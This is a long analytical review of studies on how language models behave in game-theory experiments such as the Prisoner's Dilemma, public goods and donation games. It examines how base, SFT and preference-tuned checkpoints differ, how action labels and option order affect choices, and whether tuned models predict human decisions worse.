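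Other experiments have found that models shift towards defection at the end of repeated games. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, reported this shift in ten-round games with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, "Option A" always meant defection, so a preference for that label could have raised the overall defection rate, but it would not produce a change near the end. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), an agent that had restrained itself in earlier rounds played the exact best response in the final one. The researchers conclude that its apparent concern for the other player disappeared once there was no future cooperation to protect.

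### When the prompt asks for points

Claude may also have cooperated because nobody asked it to do otherwise. Affonso used no system prompt, the standing instructions that usually precede a conversation. Neither his supplement's description of the prompts nor the shortened example in his opening figure includes an instruction to maximise points, though the supplement doesn't print any prompt in full.

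Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, gave their models that instruction. They tested five models in four one-shot dilemmas, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a three-player public goods game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected almost every time, and Gemini did so with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time, but it contributed in only about 20% of cases in the public goods game.

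Affonso's study also tested two of these models. Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 69.0% of all rounds and 32.2% of last rounds, and Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in 56.8% of all rounds. The two studies are not a controlled comparison, because a last round follows nine rounds with the same partner and a one-shot game has no history. Even so, the contrast suggests that Sonnet 4.5 cooperates when it has no stated goal and stops when a user tells it to maximise its own points. If so, its cooperation would do little harm to a user who states a goal clearly. Tewolde and colleagues did not test Opus 4.6, which cooperated far more than Sonnet 4.5 in last rounds. Repeating those rounds with and without the instruction to maximise points would show whether it also stops cooperating when given that goal.

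Models given the selfish instruction still cooperated when it was in their interest. In one condition, the game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round, above the 50% needed for a grim trigger strategy to sustain cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma. Across the four games, average payoffs rose from 7% to 59% of the way between universal defection and full cooperation. In their reasoning, the models most often cited their own payoff and equilibrium play to justify their choices.

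GPT-4o's cooperation in the one-shot games seems to reflect poor reasoning more than kindness. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which it recognised that one action was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Similar errors may have produced some of the cooperation that earlier studies attributed to trained values.

Some generosity may also have persisted despite the instruction. When players could agree on side payments before playing, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, on a scale where 1 is the payoff from full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting, although its average has an uncertainty of about ±0.29.

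### Models released since mid-2026

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and five open models in two longer games. In the first, five agents move around a grid and score a point for each apple they eat. Apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough, and cleaning it takes time that an agent could spend eating. The researchers told each agent in its prompt that only its own apples counted.

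In a team of five different models, Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning over five trials, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Opus 5.5 wrote in its notes that one of the others never cleaned, but it kept cleaning. It scored far lower than it had in a team of only its own copies, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

Even a selfish agent whose partners refuse to clean may do best by cleaning, because if nobody cleans, nobody eats. So Opus 5.5's cleaning may not have lowered its score, though it looks like self-sacrifice against a stated goal. Its score dropped because it had worse partners than before, and the drop does not show that it would have earned more by stopping.

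The second game shows more clearly how the model responds to incentives. Apples grow back only while other apples hang nearby, so an agent that leaves some on the tree helps everyone. Opus 5.5 left apples to regrow when playing with copies of itself, though less in later trials. In the mixed team, it stopped once it saw the other agents strip the trees. One of its notes reads, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." A trained reluctance to take from others would not disappear so easily.

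GPT-6 Sol was quicker to rely on others. After clearing no waste in two trials, one of its agents noted that it should let the others clean while it harvested. Teams of GPT-6 Sol cleaned less in later trials and earned less as a result. The difference between Claude and OpenAI's models therefore appears in this newer generation too, though Guo and colleagues ran only three episodes of each game per model.

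### What differences between developers can show

The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* reports that researchers from King's College London and Oxford also found clear differences between models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers ran seven tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with more than 30,000 decisions.

Affonso calls the developer the main predictor of cooperation. He suggests that Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles, shapes behaviour more consistently than other companies' RLHF. But cooperation rates vary widely within companies, from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's. He also measured whether models from the same developer explain their choices in similar words. The overall score was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1,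 so there was practically no grouping by developer. Anthropic's models did resemble each other, but OpenAI's were closer to other companies' models than to each other.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano differ in pretraining text, model size and post-training, so the gap between them cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning. Affonso also did not measure how harmless each model was. Linking harmlessness to cooperation would require at least some evidence that models that avoid harm more in conversation also cooperate more in games.

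Models that share a name can play very differently. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash cooperated 49.4% of the time in Affonso's games, while Qwen3-30B almost always defected in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), Qwen stayed close to the Nash equilibrium and Llama came closer to human behaviour. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen cooperated in every round. These studies used different games and prompts, which may affect the results as much as which company trained the model.

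In the last of these experiments, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed, as expected if they cooperated partly to build a relationship. Qwen's cooperation rate was the same in both conditions, while that of Phi, a small Microsoft model, rose from 28% with a fixed partner to 50% with changing partners. Qwen was clearly not cooperating to build a relationship, but its constant cooperation could reflect concern for its partner or just a stock answer to a familiar game.

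## The same models before and after tuning

Checkpoints from one lineage share the same pretraining, unlike the 25 finished products that Affonso compared. If choices change between two successive checkpoints by more than chance, the training in between caused the change, so comparing checkpoints is the most direct test of whether tuning makes models cooperative. A base model may already favour cooperation (researchers have found an internal signal for it in one), and preference tuning only shifts the probabilities it starts from. High cooperation in a finished assistant can therefore be attributed to tuning only if an earlier checkpoint cooperated less.

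Companies that sell closed models do not publish the base versions, so researchers can only compare models before and after tuning when the models are open. Base models also have not learned to follow instructions. They continue text, so a base model's "choice" in a game may reflect the layout of the prompt more than the payoffs.

### An early comparison with GPT-3

Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, came close to such a test with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. They turned several games into short stories about people, companies and countries, and measured the probability that each model gave each option. Among the "instruct" versions, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, larger models were more likely to recommend equal splits in the dictator game, punishments in proportion to the harm done, and cooperation in the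 Prisoner's Dilemma. The versions without this tuning showed no such trend. They concluded that instruction tuning played a crucial role.

Their ultimatum game gives the clearest sign of a fairness norm. The larger instruct models were more likely to recommend rejecting a stingy offer, even though in this version the proposer kept its share either way and a receiver who refused only lost money.

The evidence from the Prisoner's Dilemma is much weaker. GPT-3 wrote 136 of the 182 scenarios, and crowdworkers checked them. When the researchers rechecked a sample of 20, they disagreed with the crowdworkers' verdict on 85%. If a scenario did not describe a dilemma, cooperating may have been the sensible choice. The instruct models also differed in both size and release date, so tuning was not the only thing that changed from one model to the next.

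The fair answers were a default that a prompt could override. When Chan and colleagues told the largest instruct model to act as a game theorist, it recommended far fewer equal splits and cooperated much less. It made no significant difference whether the encounter was described as a single meeting or an endless series, though a strategic player would treat the two very differently.

### Seven lineages in repeated play

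*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three checkpoints from each of seven open model lineages with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, a version after SFT, and a later version called Aligned. In six lineages, the Aligned checkpoint had gone through preference tuning (DPO in four, RLHF in two). In the seventh, DeepSeekMath, the last stage was reinforcement learning on mathematics, so its results don't show the effect of tuning on human preferences.

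Each checkpoint played seven games against copies of itself for 200 rounds, under 84 combinations of payoffs and other settings. Players were told to maximise their points in the long run and that there was a 99% chance of another round after each one. They could see the last two rounds in one condition and the last forty in the other. The model wrote a short rationale before choosing.

In the donation game, a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, each player starts with 2 points and can give up points to benefit each of the others. In the shared resource game, players choose between taking a little and taking more from a shared supply. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone receives a reward if at least one player gives up points to volunteer. In the assurance game, players either join a project that succeeds only if enough of them take part or choose a safe payoff. The table gives cooperation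 rates with forty visible rounds, averaged over lineages and payoffs.

| Game | Base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Donation | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Shared resource | 65% | 31% | 23% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance | 87% | 76% | 78% |

The trust game shows the same order, with base models cooperating most. In every game, cooperation falls at SFT and changes much less afterwards. If RLHF had given these models a lasting readiness to cooperate, the Aligned column should be the highest.

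Tuning moved play away from the cooperative choice in most games, but towards it in the seventh, the traveler's dilemma. In this game, two players each name an amount. If the amounts are equal, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower amount, with a bonus for the player who named it and a penalty for the other. Both do well by naming high amounts, but each gains by slightly undercutting the other. On a scale from 0 for the lowest amount to 100 for the highest, base models averaged about 40, SFT models 67 and Aligned models 62.

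### The averages hide opposite changes

The lineages differ so much that an average across them can mislead, so the next table shows them separately for the two games in which a contribution always adds to the group's total. The figures are again averaged over payoffs.

| Lineage | Public goods: base | SFT | Aligned | Donation: base | SFT | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 100% | 10% | 5% |
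| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | 96% | 9% | 4% |
| Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% | 89% | 14% | 6% |
| Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% | 48% | 27% | 15% |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | 42% | 31% | 35% |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | 2% | 0% | 1% |

In the public goods game, the average decline comes entirely from the three lineages whose base models contributed almost every time. In the other four, the average contribution rate rose from about 28% for base models to 38% after SFT and 47% for the Aligned checkpoints. Grouping lineages by their starting point exaggerates this contrast, because a rate that starts at 99% has almost no room to rise, while one that starts at 10% has little room to fall. OLMo 3's small increase is also well within the variation between its runs. Even so, it would be misleading to say that tuning generally reduces contributions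 in this game.

The decline in the donation game is more consistent. Six of the seven Aligned checkpoints donated less than their base model, including Zephyr and InternLM2, which both started near the middle of the range. The exception, Nemotron-Cascade, rarely donated at any stage.

Only the step from SFT to Aligned can show an effect of preference tuning, and DeepSeekMath distorts the average for that step because its mathematics training cut public goods contributions from 36% to 4%. Without DeepSeekMath, average contributions rose slightly, from 38% for the SFT checkpoints to 42% for the Aligned ones, though most of this increase comes from Zephyr. In the donation game, the average still falls by about four percentage points. So preference tuning has a small average effect in both games, but in opposite directions.

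Zephyr's DPO stage raised contributions in the public goods game from 54% to 89% while nearly halving donations, although the two games have very similar payoffs. With three players and a return of 0.4 for each contributed point, contributing a point costs a player 0.6 and gives each of the others 0.4. In one version of the donation game, donating also costs 0.6 and gives each of the others 0.42. The aligned Zephyr contributed 84% of the time at that return and donated 15% of the time at that benefit-to-cost ratio. The published rates pool group sizes and donation costs, so the match is not exact, but a stable concern for the other players' points could hardly produce so large a gap. The wording of the two games, or the model's associations with them, must matter a great deal.

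### Generosity or indifference in base models

A player who wants to help others without sacrificing too much should contribute less as helping requires a larger sacrifice. The base models' average contribution rate fell only from 60% to 57% when the return on a contributed point fell from 0.8 to 0.4, while the Aligned models' rate fell from 42% to 31%. The base models of SmolLM2, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3 contributed at least 98% of the time at every return. In the donation game, the base models donated 54% of the time on average, whether a donation gave the others 2.4 or 1.1 times what the donor gave up.

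SmolLM2's base model shows why high cooperation rates are poor evidence of generosity. It cooperated at least 99% of the time in the five games of the first table, but in the traveler's dilemma it made nearly the lowest possible claims, which is the least cooperative choice. Concern for others cannot explain both results, but a habit of picking the first listed option would, if cooperation and the lowest claim were listed first. The model may also repeat choices that already appear in the game record, because it was trained to continue text.

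OLMo 3's base model does respond to the payoffs. It volunteered 83% of the time when the cost was low and 30% when the cost was most of the benefit. Liu and colleagues point out that two other base models respond to the length of the visible history. But if a base model chooses the same action whatever the cost, a lower rate after tuning may mean only that the model has started to take the game into account. It does not show that SFT removed a concern for others, because the base model may not have had one.

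### The memory curse

Language models tend to cooperate less when they can see more past rounds. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers named this effect the memory curse, and the new study measures how it changes with training. Across the six games with a cooperative action, increasing the visible history from two rounds to forty lowered average cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in base models, 8.1 in SFT models and 10.9 in Aligned models. Cooperation fell in all seven lineages at both the SFT and Aligned stages. Five of the base models cooperated the same amount or slightly more with the longer history.

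About 70% of the additional drop was already present after SFT. The SFT models lost 6.9 points more than their base models, though with only seven lineages the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 13.7 points. The drop grew by another 2.8 points from SFT to Aligned, but the interval for that increase includes zero, so preference tuning may have added nothing to the memory curse. Tuning weakened the curse in InternLM2, where the base model lost 7.6 points with the longer history and the SFT and Aligned versions each lost less than three.

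Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be a feedback loop in which a player sees its partner defect and stops cooperating, the partner sees this in turn, and neither resumes. An old defection soon disappears from the prompt when only two rounds are visible, but with forty it stays there long after both players would have done better to cooperate again.

In self-play, every player changes with the checkpoint, so the results cannot show whether tuned models react more strongly to defection or just encounter more of it. The researchers therefore gave the SFT and Aligned versions identical records from earlier public goods games, or hid the records. When the models were told that the game was likely to continue, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points for SFT models and 22 for Aligned models. When they were told that it was the last round, the drops were 16 points for SFT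 models and 12 for Aligned models. Both kinds of model react to past behaviour, but there is no clear evidence that preference tuning strengthens the reaction.

### More defection was not better play

The payoffs are evidence against reading the decline in cooperation as a gain in rationality. The prompt asked for points in the long run, and a 99% chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation with a grim trigger under every payoff in both the public goods and donation games. In the donation game, the required chance of continuing is the donor's cost divided by the total benefit to the other two players. At the least favourable benefit-to-cost ratio, 1.1, it is about 91%.

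Liu and colleagues found that the tuned groups also earned less on average in both games, more consistently across lineages in the donation game. If a donor in that game gives up 0.6 points and each of the other two players gains 0.6, the average payoff per round is 2 points plus 0.6 times the donation rate. At that benefit-to-cost ratio, base models donated 53% of the time and Aligned models 9%, which would give about 2.32 and 2.05 points, compared with 2.60 if everyone always donated.

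However, self-play overstates how well a player that always cooperates would do, because that player never meets anyone who exploits it. SmolLM2's base model would earn the minimum against two defectors. Once a group of tuned models has stopped cooperating, a single player that starts donating again loses points unless the others follow. Each player's choice may therefore be a reasonable response to its partners, even though the group does badly.

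In the volunteer's dilemma, a lower rate of volunteering is not necessarily a failure to cooperate, because one volunteer is enough and any others give up some of their payoff without adding any benefit. Base models volunteered 76% of the time, so most groups of three would have had more volunteers than they needed.

### One-shot choices and the last round

Repeated play mixes a model's inclinations with its reactions to partners. A one-shot game has no history, so it is closer to the situation that the RLHF explanation describes. In one-shot games, preference tuning raised cooperation somewhat. The Aligned checkpoints contributed 8.6 points more than the SFT ones in the one-shot public goods game, but 0.8 points less in repeated play with forty visible rounds. In the volunteer's dilemma, they cooperated 2.7 points more than the SFT checkpoints in one-shot play but 7.3 points less in repeated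 play, and the difference fell in all seven lineages. Individual lineages vary widely around most of these averages.

Nemotron-Cascade is the only model for which the paper gives the base version's one-shot rates. Liu and colleagues followed it through seven stages. After RLHF, its developer, NVIDIA, used reinforcement learning to reward it for following explicit instructions, answering mathematics problems correctly, writing working code and, finally, repairing software. The table shows average cooperation over the six games.

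| Stage | One-shot | Two visible rounds | Forty visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| SFT | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| RLHF | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| Instruction following | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| Mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| Code | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| Software engineering | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

RLHF raised one-shot cooperation by almost 12 points, as the common explanation predicts. But this only partly reversed the 19-point fall during SFT, and RLHF also lowered cooperation with a long history by 7 points. Training to follow instructions then raised all three rates, each by more than RLHF had, although it rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on the answer. A rise in cooperation after tuning therefore need not come from a reward for kindness.

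With forty visible rounds, the rate fell 16 points between the base model and the RLHF checkpoint, then returned almost exactly to the base model's level by the end of the sequence. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would therefore suggest that post-training had no effect on it. Most of the other lineages in the study end at preference tuning, so later stages, if they had any, might have changed their results too.

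The instruction-following stage also made the model less responsive to incentives. Across five of the games, the model after RLHF cooperated 12.6 points less under the payoffs least favourable to cooperation than under the most favourable. After the instruction-following stage, this gap was less than one point. By the last stage it had returned to 12.8 points, though the model still cooperated much more than it had after RLHF. So a model can become more cooperative with or without becoming less responsive to incentives.

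Liu and colleagues also tested whether models would cooperate when they had nothing to gain from it. They gave all three kinds of checkpoint the same invented histories and told them the current round was the last. In the public goods game, contributing in the last round always loses points, yet the models contributed 73.7% of the time on average, almost the same as when they were told another round was likely (73.2%). This average includes the base models, so tuning alone cannot explain the cooperation. When SFT and Aligned models were shown real records from earlier games and asked to give a rationale first, they contributed only about 35% of the time in an announced last round.

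In the shared resource game, the prospect of further rounds raised restraint by 6 points in base models, 14 in SFT models and 25 in Aligned models. This suggests that tuning taught the models to hold back when doing so could benefit them later. A fixed aversion to taking from others would have kept them equally restrained in the last round. The results from the traveler's dilemma do not fit this reading, however. Repeated play could sustain high claims in that game, but the prospect of more rounds lowered claims, most of all in the Aligned models.

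The largest model compared here has 8 billion parameters, and small models often play the last round of a game the same way they play earlier ones. These results therefore don't establish how tuning affects a frontier model such as Claude Opus 4.6.

### Playing and predicting

Two larger studies also compare base models with tuned ones, but they measure how well a model predicts people, which is a different ability from playing well or kindly. For example, a player who always chooses the Nash equilibrium would predict human opponents badly.

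Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models from 23 families. Each prompt contained the rules, the participant's role and the history of the game, and ended where the participant had to decide. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each possible decision and correlated these probabilities with 10,050 human decisions. In the games, participants bargained over a sum of money, negotiated a price, decided whether to believe a seller, or played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Battle of the Sexes.

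The base model predicted human decisions better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22. These counts exclude pairs in which a model put too little probability on valid decisions or neither model predicted well. With those pairs included, the base model was still better in 380 comparisons and worse in 100. The base models' advantage also grew with model size. In bargaining, the typical gap between the base and tuned models' correlations with human decisions rose from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the base model's predictions correlated with human decisions at 0.39 and the tuned model's at −0.27.

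In one-shot games, the result reverses. Tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on 2,416 games with two players and two actions, and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. They also won most comparisons in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, when there was no history yet. Across the one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.41 on average, and the base models' at 0.28.

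### Is it a normative bias?

Shapira and colleagues call this pattern a normative bias. On their account, raters approve of cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, so tuning teaches a model how people ought to behave and makes it less accurate about how they bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. If they are right, the result would support the idea that trained fairness distorts strategic judgement.

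However, the argument uses "normative" to mean both what raters approve of, such as sharing and cooperating, and what game theory prescribes. The researchers measured the second when they compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium. The two conflict in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is fair but defecting is the equilibrium choice. A shift towards the equilibrium is evidence that tuned models give more textbook answers, but not that they have become fairer. In this game, it would suggest they have become less fair.

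Even that inference is weak for any particular game. The correlation covers twelve types of game with different equilibria, whereas every Prisoner's Dilemma has the same equilibrium, so a higher overall correlation does not show that tuned models predict more defection in the dilemmas. The lotteries are also a problem for the fairness account, because they involve no partner to be fair to, and tuned models predicted those choices better too.

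The main measure also detects excessive kindness poorly. It is a correlation, which ignores any constant shift, so a model that overestimated the chance of cooperation by 20 points in every situation would score the same as one that got the level right. Tuned models must therefore have misjudged which situations lead people to accept or refuse. Excessive kindness could cause this if a model predicted near-certain cooperation everywhere and so lost the differences between situations, but the scores alone cannot show whether that happened.

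The different prompts test more directly whether tuned models failed because they expected everyone to be fair. If so, telling them that the participant wanted to maximise personal gain should have helped. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won by 101 to 5 with the standard prompt, by 100 to 6 when the prompt described a selfish participant, and by 98 to 4 when it described one who valued fairness. Describing the participant's motives therefore did little to close the gap.

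The switch after the first round may also have another explanation. Base models are trained to continue texts, and a game's history is a text with a pattern in it. Someone who has refused two offers may well refuse the third, and a model that extends patterns well will predict this without any theory of fairness. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether the base models' advantage comes from modelling the opponent, using the history or something else. They do rule out a general loss of ability from tuning, because the tuned models win on one-shot games and lotteries.

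Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar loss far outside strategic games. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains almost 26 million responses from more than 208,000 participants in hundreds of behavioural experiments. They measured the probability each model assigned to people's actual responses. In almost every direct comparison, the base model predicted these responses better than versions with further training.

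The loss averaged 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training to process images. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but they grow in newer models. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the loss from instruction tuning rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models became better at predicting people.

There is no obvious reason for image training to reward fairness, and reasoning training rewards correct answers. The largest losses were in reasoning and psycholinguistic tasks, such as deciding whether a string of letters is a real word, rather than in social decisions. Binz and colleagues suggest that a bias towards correct answers could explain the losses in reasoning tasks. A learned preference for fair or harmless behaviour cannot explain losses across so many kinds of task, though it may still contribute in particular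 games.

Overconfidence cannot be the only cause of the loss, because Binz and colleagues found that the tuned models also picked the human response less accurately. A model that was only overconfident might give 95% to the most common response where people split 60–40. It would score badly on probability but still pick the most common response.

Differences in scoring may help explain why tuned models predicted people's choices better than their untuned versions on one-shot games and lotteries in Shapira and colleagues' study, but worse in every domain of Binz and colleagues' study. The first study compared predictions with the share of people choosing each option, so a model could be far too confident and still rank the problems correctly. The second scored the prediction of each individual response, which penalises misplaced confidence heavily.

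Further training can make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier version of the dataset. On tasks outside its training set, it predicted people's responses 0.28 standard deviations better than it had before fine-tuning.

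## Action words and the internal signal for cooperation

Zephyr chose very differently in two games with similar payoffs, which suggests that models respond partly to the wording. Researchers can check this by changing the words while keeping the payoffs fixed. A player should make the same choices each time, whether it has a stable concern for its partner or only wants points.

### Five versions of one dilemma

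In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 32 and 72 billion. Each model played 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own total payoff over many rounds and to answer with one word.

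The first version of the prompt named the game, called the actions Cooperate and Defect, and stated that mutual defection is the Nash equilibrium. The second left out the statement about the equilibrium. The third also dropped the game's name and presented a neutral task for two players. The fourth doubled every payoff and added one, which turned 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 11, 7, 3 and 1. The fifth replaced Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

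| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named game | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No equilibrium statement | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| No name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated almost every time when the actions had their usual names, and about half as often or less when the names were removed. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos conclude that the words trigger the cooperation.

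Llama 8B does not fit this account. It cooperated far more when the actions were called Circle and Square than in the named game, so the name of the game seems to have made it defect. Doubling every payoff and adding one then raised its cooperation from 51% to 100%. No fixed weighting of its own and its partner's points can explain that, because any such weighting would rank the outcomes the same way before and after the change.

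The Circle and Square results also depend on how the model picks its answer. The table's figures come from random sampling. When the models always gave their most likely answer, Qwen 32B cooperated in 8% of rounds with the neutral labels, and Qwen 72B cooperated in every round. A model can therefore cooperate throughout a game without seeing the word "cooperate".

### Random dilemmas

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated 48 games with random payoffs and actions labeled Circle and Square. Six were social dilemmas, in which the larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. Llama 8B cooperated 95% of the time in one of the six and at most 31% of the time in the other five.

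These rates cover only the first player. The paper also gives each pair's distance from equilibrium, on a scale where 0 is mutual defection and 2 is full cooperation. If the players cooperate at rates a and b, the squared distance is 2a² + 2b², so we can estimate the second player's rate. In the dilemma where Llama 70B cooperated 39% of the time as first player, the distance was 1.12, so the model must have cooperated about 69% of the time as second player. The larger models therefore cooperated more in these games than the published range suggests.

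The difference between how a model plays as first and second player can be hard to explain by any motive. In the fifth dilemma, the first player can give its partner 6 points by giving up 1 or 2, and Llama 8B never did so. The second player has to give up 3 points to give its partner 2 or 3, and Llama 8B did so about two thirds of the time, although its three runs varied widely. A selfish player would never make the second player's sacrifice, but a player who cared about its partner would be more willing to make the first player's.

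The paper attributes the models' failure to play the equilibrium to a circuit triggered by words "rather than missing competence". The results from the random games suggest that the models also lacked competence. Qwen 72B played close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, Qwen 32B in 17%, Llama 8B in 8% and Llama 70B in none.

### Playing against other models

The larger models' cooperation in the named game depended on their partner. Two different large models cooperated with each other in every round, but when one of them played Llama 8B, both players defected in almost every round. The distances of 0.07 to 0.09 mean the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos call this contagion, but a tit-for-tat player would do the same against a defector.

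This makes the full cooperation between large models look less like an error. Mutual defection is the equilibrium of a single round, but the prompts described a game of many rounds with no stated end. Over 50 rounds, two models that always cooperate earn 150 points each, while two that always defect earn 50 each. The familiar words led the larger models to a result that served the goal in the prompt better than the result they reached with neutral labels. Two players who each cooperate at random half the time earn 2.25 points a round on average, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. Announcing a last round would have better tested whether the words lead a model to give up points.

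### Cooperation without the word

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in most of Affonso's games even though he had replaced the action names with neutral letters, so the word "cooperate" cannot be the general explanation for cooperation. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, the study whose method he followed, also found that models' patterns of play were stable across robustness checks.

Other changes in presentation affect some current models but not others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave 14 models realistic stories structured as games, with and without numerical payoffs. In stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken (a game in which each player wants the other to back down), adding the payoffs raised equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points on average and lowered choices that were best for the players together by 10.6 points. Most of this shift came from the GPT-5 family,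 Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed. When the researchers gave only the payoffs of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, without stories, the vast majority of models chose the equilibrium.

Payoff numbers make a story look like a textbook exercise, so a model may switch to the textbook answer, which is to defect. If so, its cooperation in the story and its defection in the payoff matrix could both be learned responses to the type of text.

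### The order and labels of the options

Neutral labels also cause a problem, because models often prefer one label or position. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* with the Stag Hunt, in which two players do best by hunting a stag together but can play safe by hunting a hare. When A meant hare and B meant stag, GPT-4o chose the stag every time. When the researchers swapped the labels, it chose the hare 75% of the time. It mostly chose B in both versions, so a researcher who used only one would have reported that the model was either very trusting or cautious.

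They found similar preferences in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When GPT-3.5 had to answer without reasoning, it chose A two thirds of the time if the prompt listed A first, and never if it listed B first. Llama-3-8B, the small Llama model in the word-swap experiment, chose A 75% of the time whether A meant cooperating or defecting.

This preference could help explain why the same model cooperated 72% of the time when the actions were named Circle and Square, since Circle was the cooperative action and came first. It doesn't explain everything, because in the dilemma where Llama 8B cooperated 95% of the time, the cooperative action came second for the first player. Order may also have affected the Battle of the Sexes in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's study. In 11 of 12 pairings, the players settled mostly or entirely on the opera, which the first player prefers and the prompt listed first.

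Herr and colleagues also describe a payoff bias, in which a model picks the action with the largest possible gain without considering what the partner is likely to do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4-Turbo tended to choose the action with the largest possible joint gain. This could reflect concern for the partner, but it could also result from looking for the cell with the highest total payoff.

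Affonso's random letters and shuffled options do not remove payoff bias, and they cannot test the effect of the words themselves. To test that effect, a researcher can keep the words "cooperate" and "defect" but swap their payoffs, as *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) does in the prison version of the dilemma. After the swap, a model should switch words only if it follows the payoffs.

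### Friends, colleagues and rivals

The story around a game can matter as much as the names of the actions. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) combined four games with five settings: a chat between friends, a conversation between teammates, a business meeting, an environmental negotiation and a diplomatic meeting. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each played all 20 combinations 300 times. The prompts described the encounter as a single meeting and told the model to maximise its own benefit, according to the researchers' summary, *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Heydari and Lore, 2024).

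The friends setting raised cooperation in all three models, despite that instruction. GPT-3.5 otherwise tended to defect, and its choices depended more on the setting than on the game. It often defected even in the Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating is best for both the player and the partner. Selfishness doesn't explain that choice, so its defections in other games are poor evidence of strategic skill.

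GPT-4's choices depended mostly on the game. It usually defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Snowdrift, where each player would like the other to do the work, and cooperated in the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Delight. Lorè and Heydari note that it distinguished only between these two pairs of games. In the first pair, a player earned the highest payoff, 10 points, by defecting against a cooperator. In the second, both players earned it by cooperating. GPT-4 may simply have picked the action that could earn 10 points, as a model with payoff bias would. Llama 2 told the games apart better, but its choices depended more on the setting.

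A friendly setting may affect a model's choices for reasons other than preference tuning. The model may have learned from human-written text, in which friends often help each other. Lorè and Heydari point out that human players also change their choices depending on whether an experimenter presents the same game as a Wall Street venture or a community project. The friends setting may also make a model more confident that its partner will cooperate, which is a good reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt.

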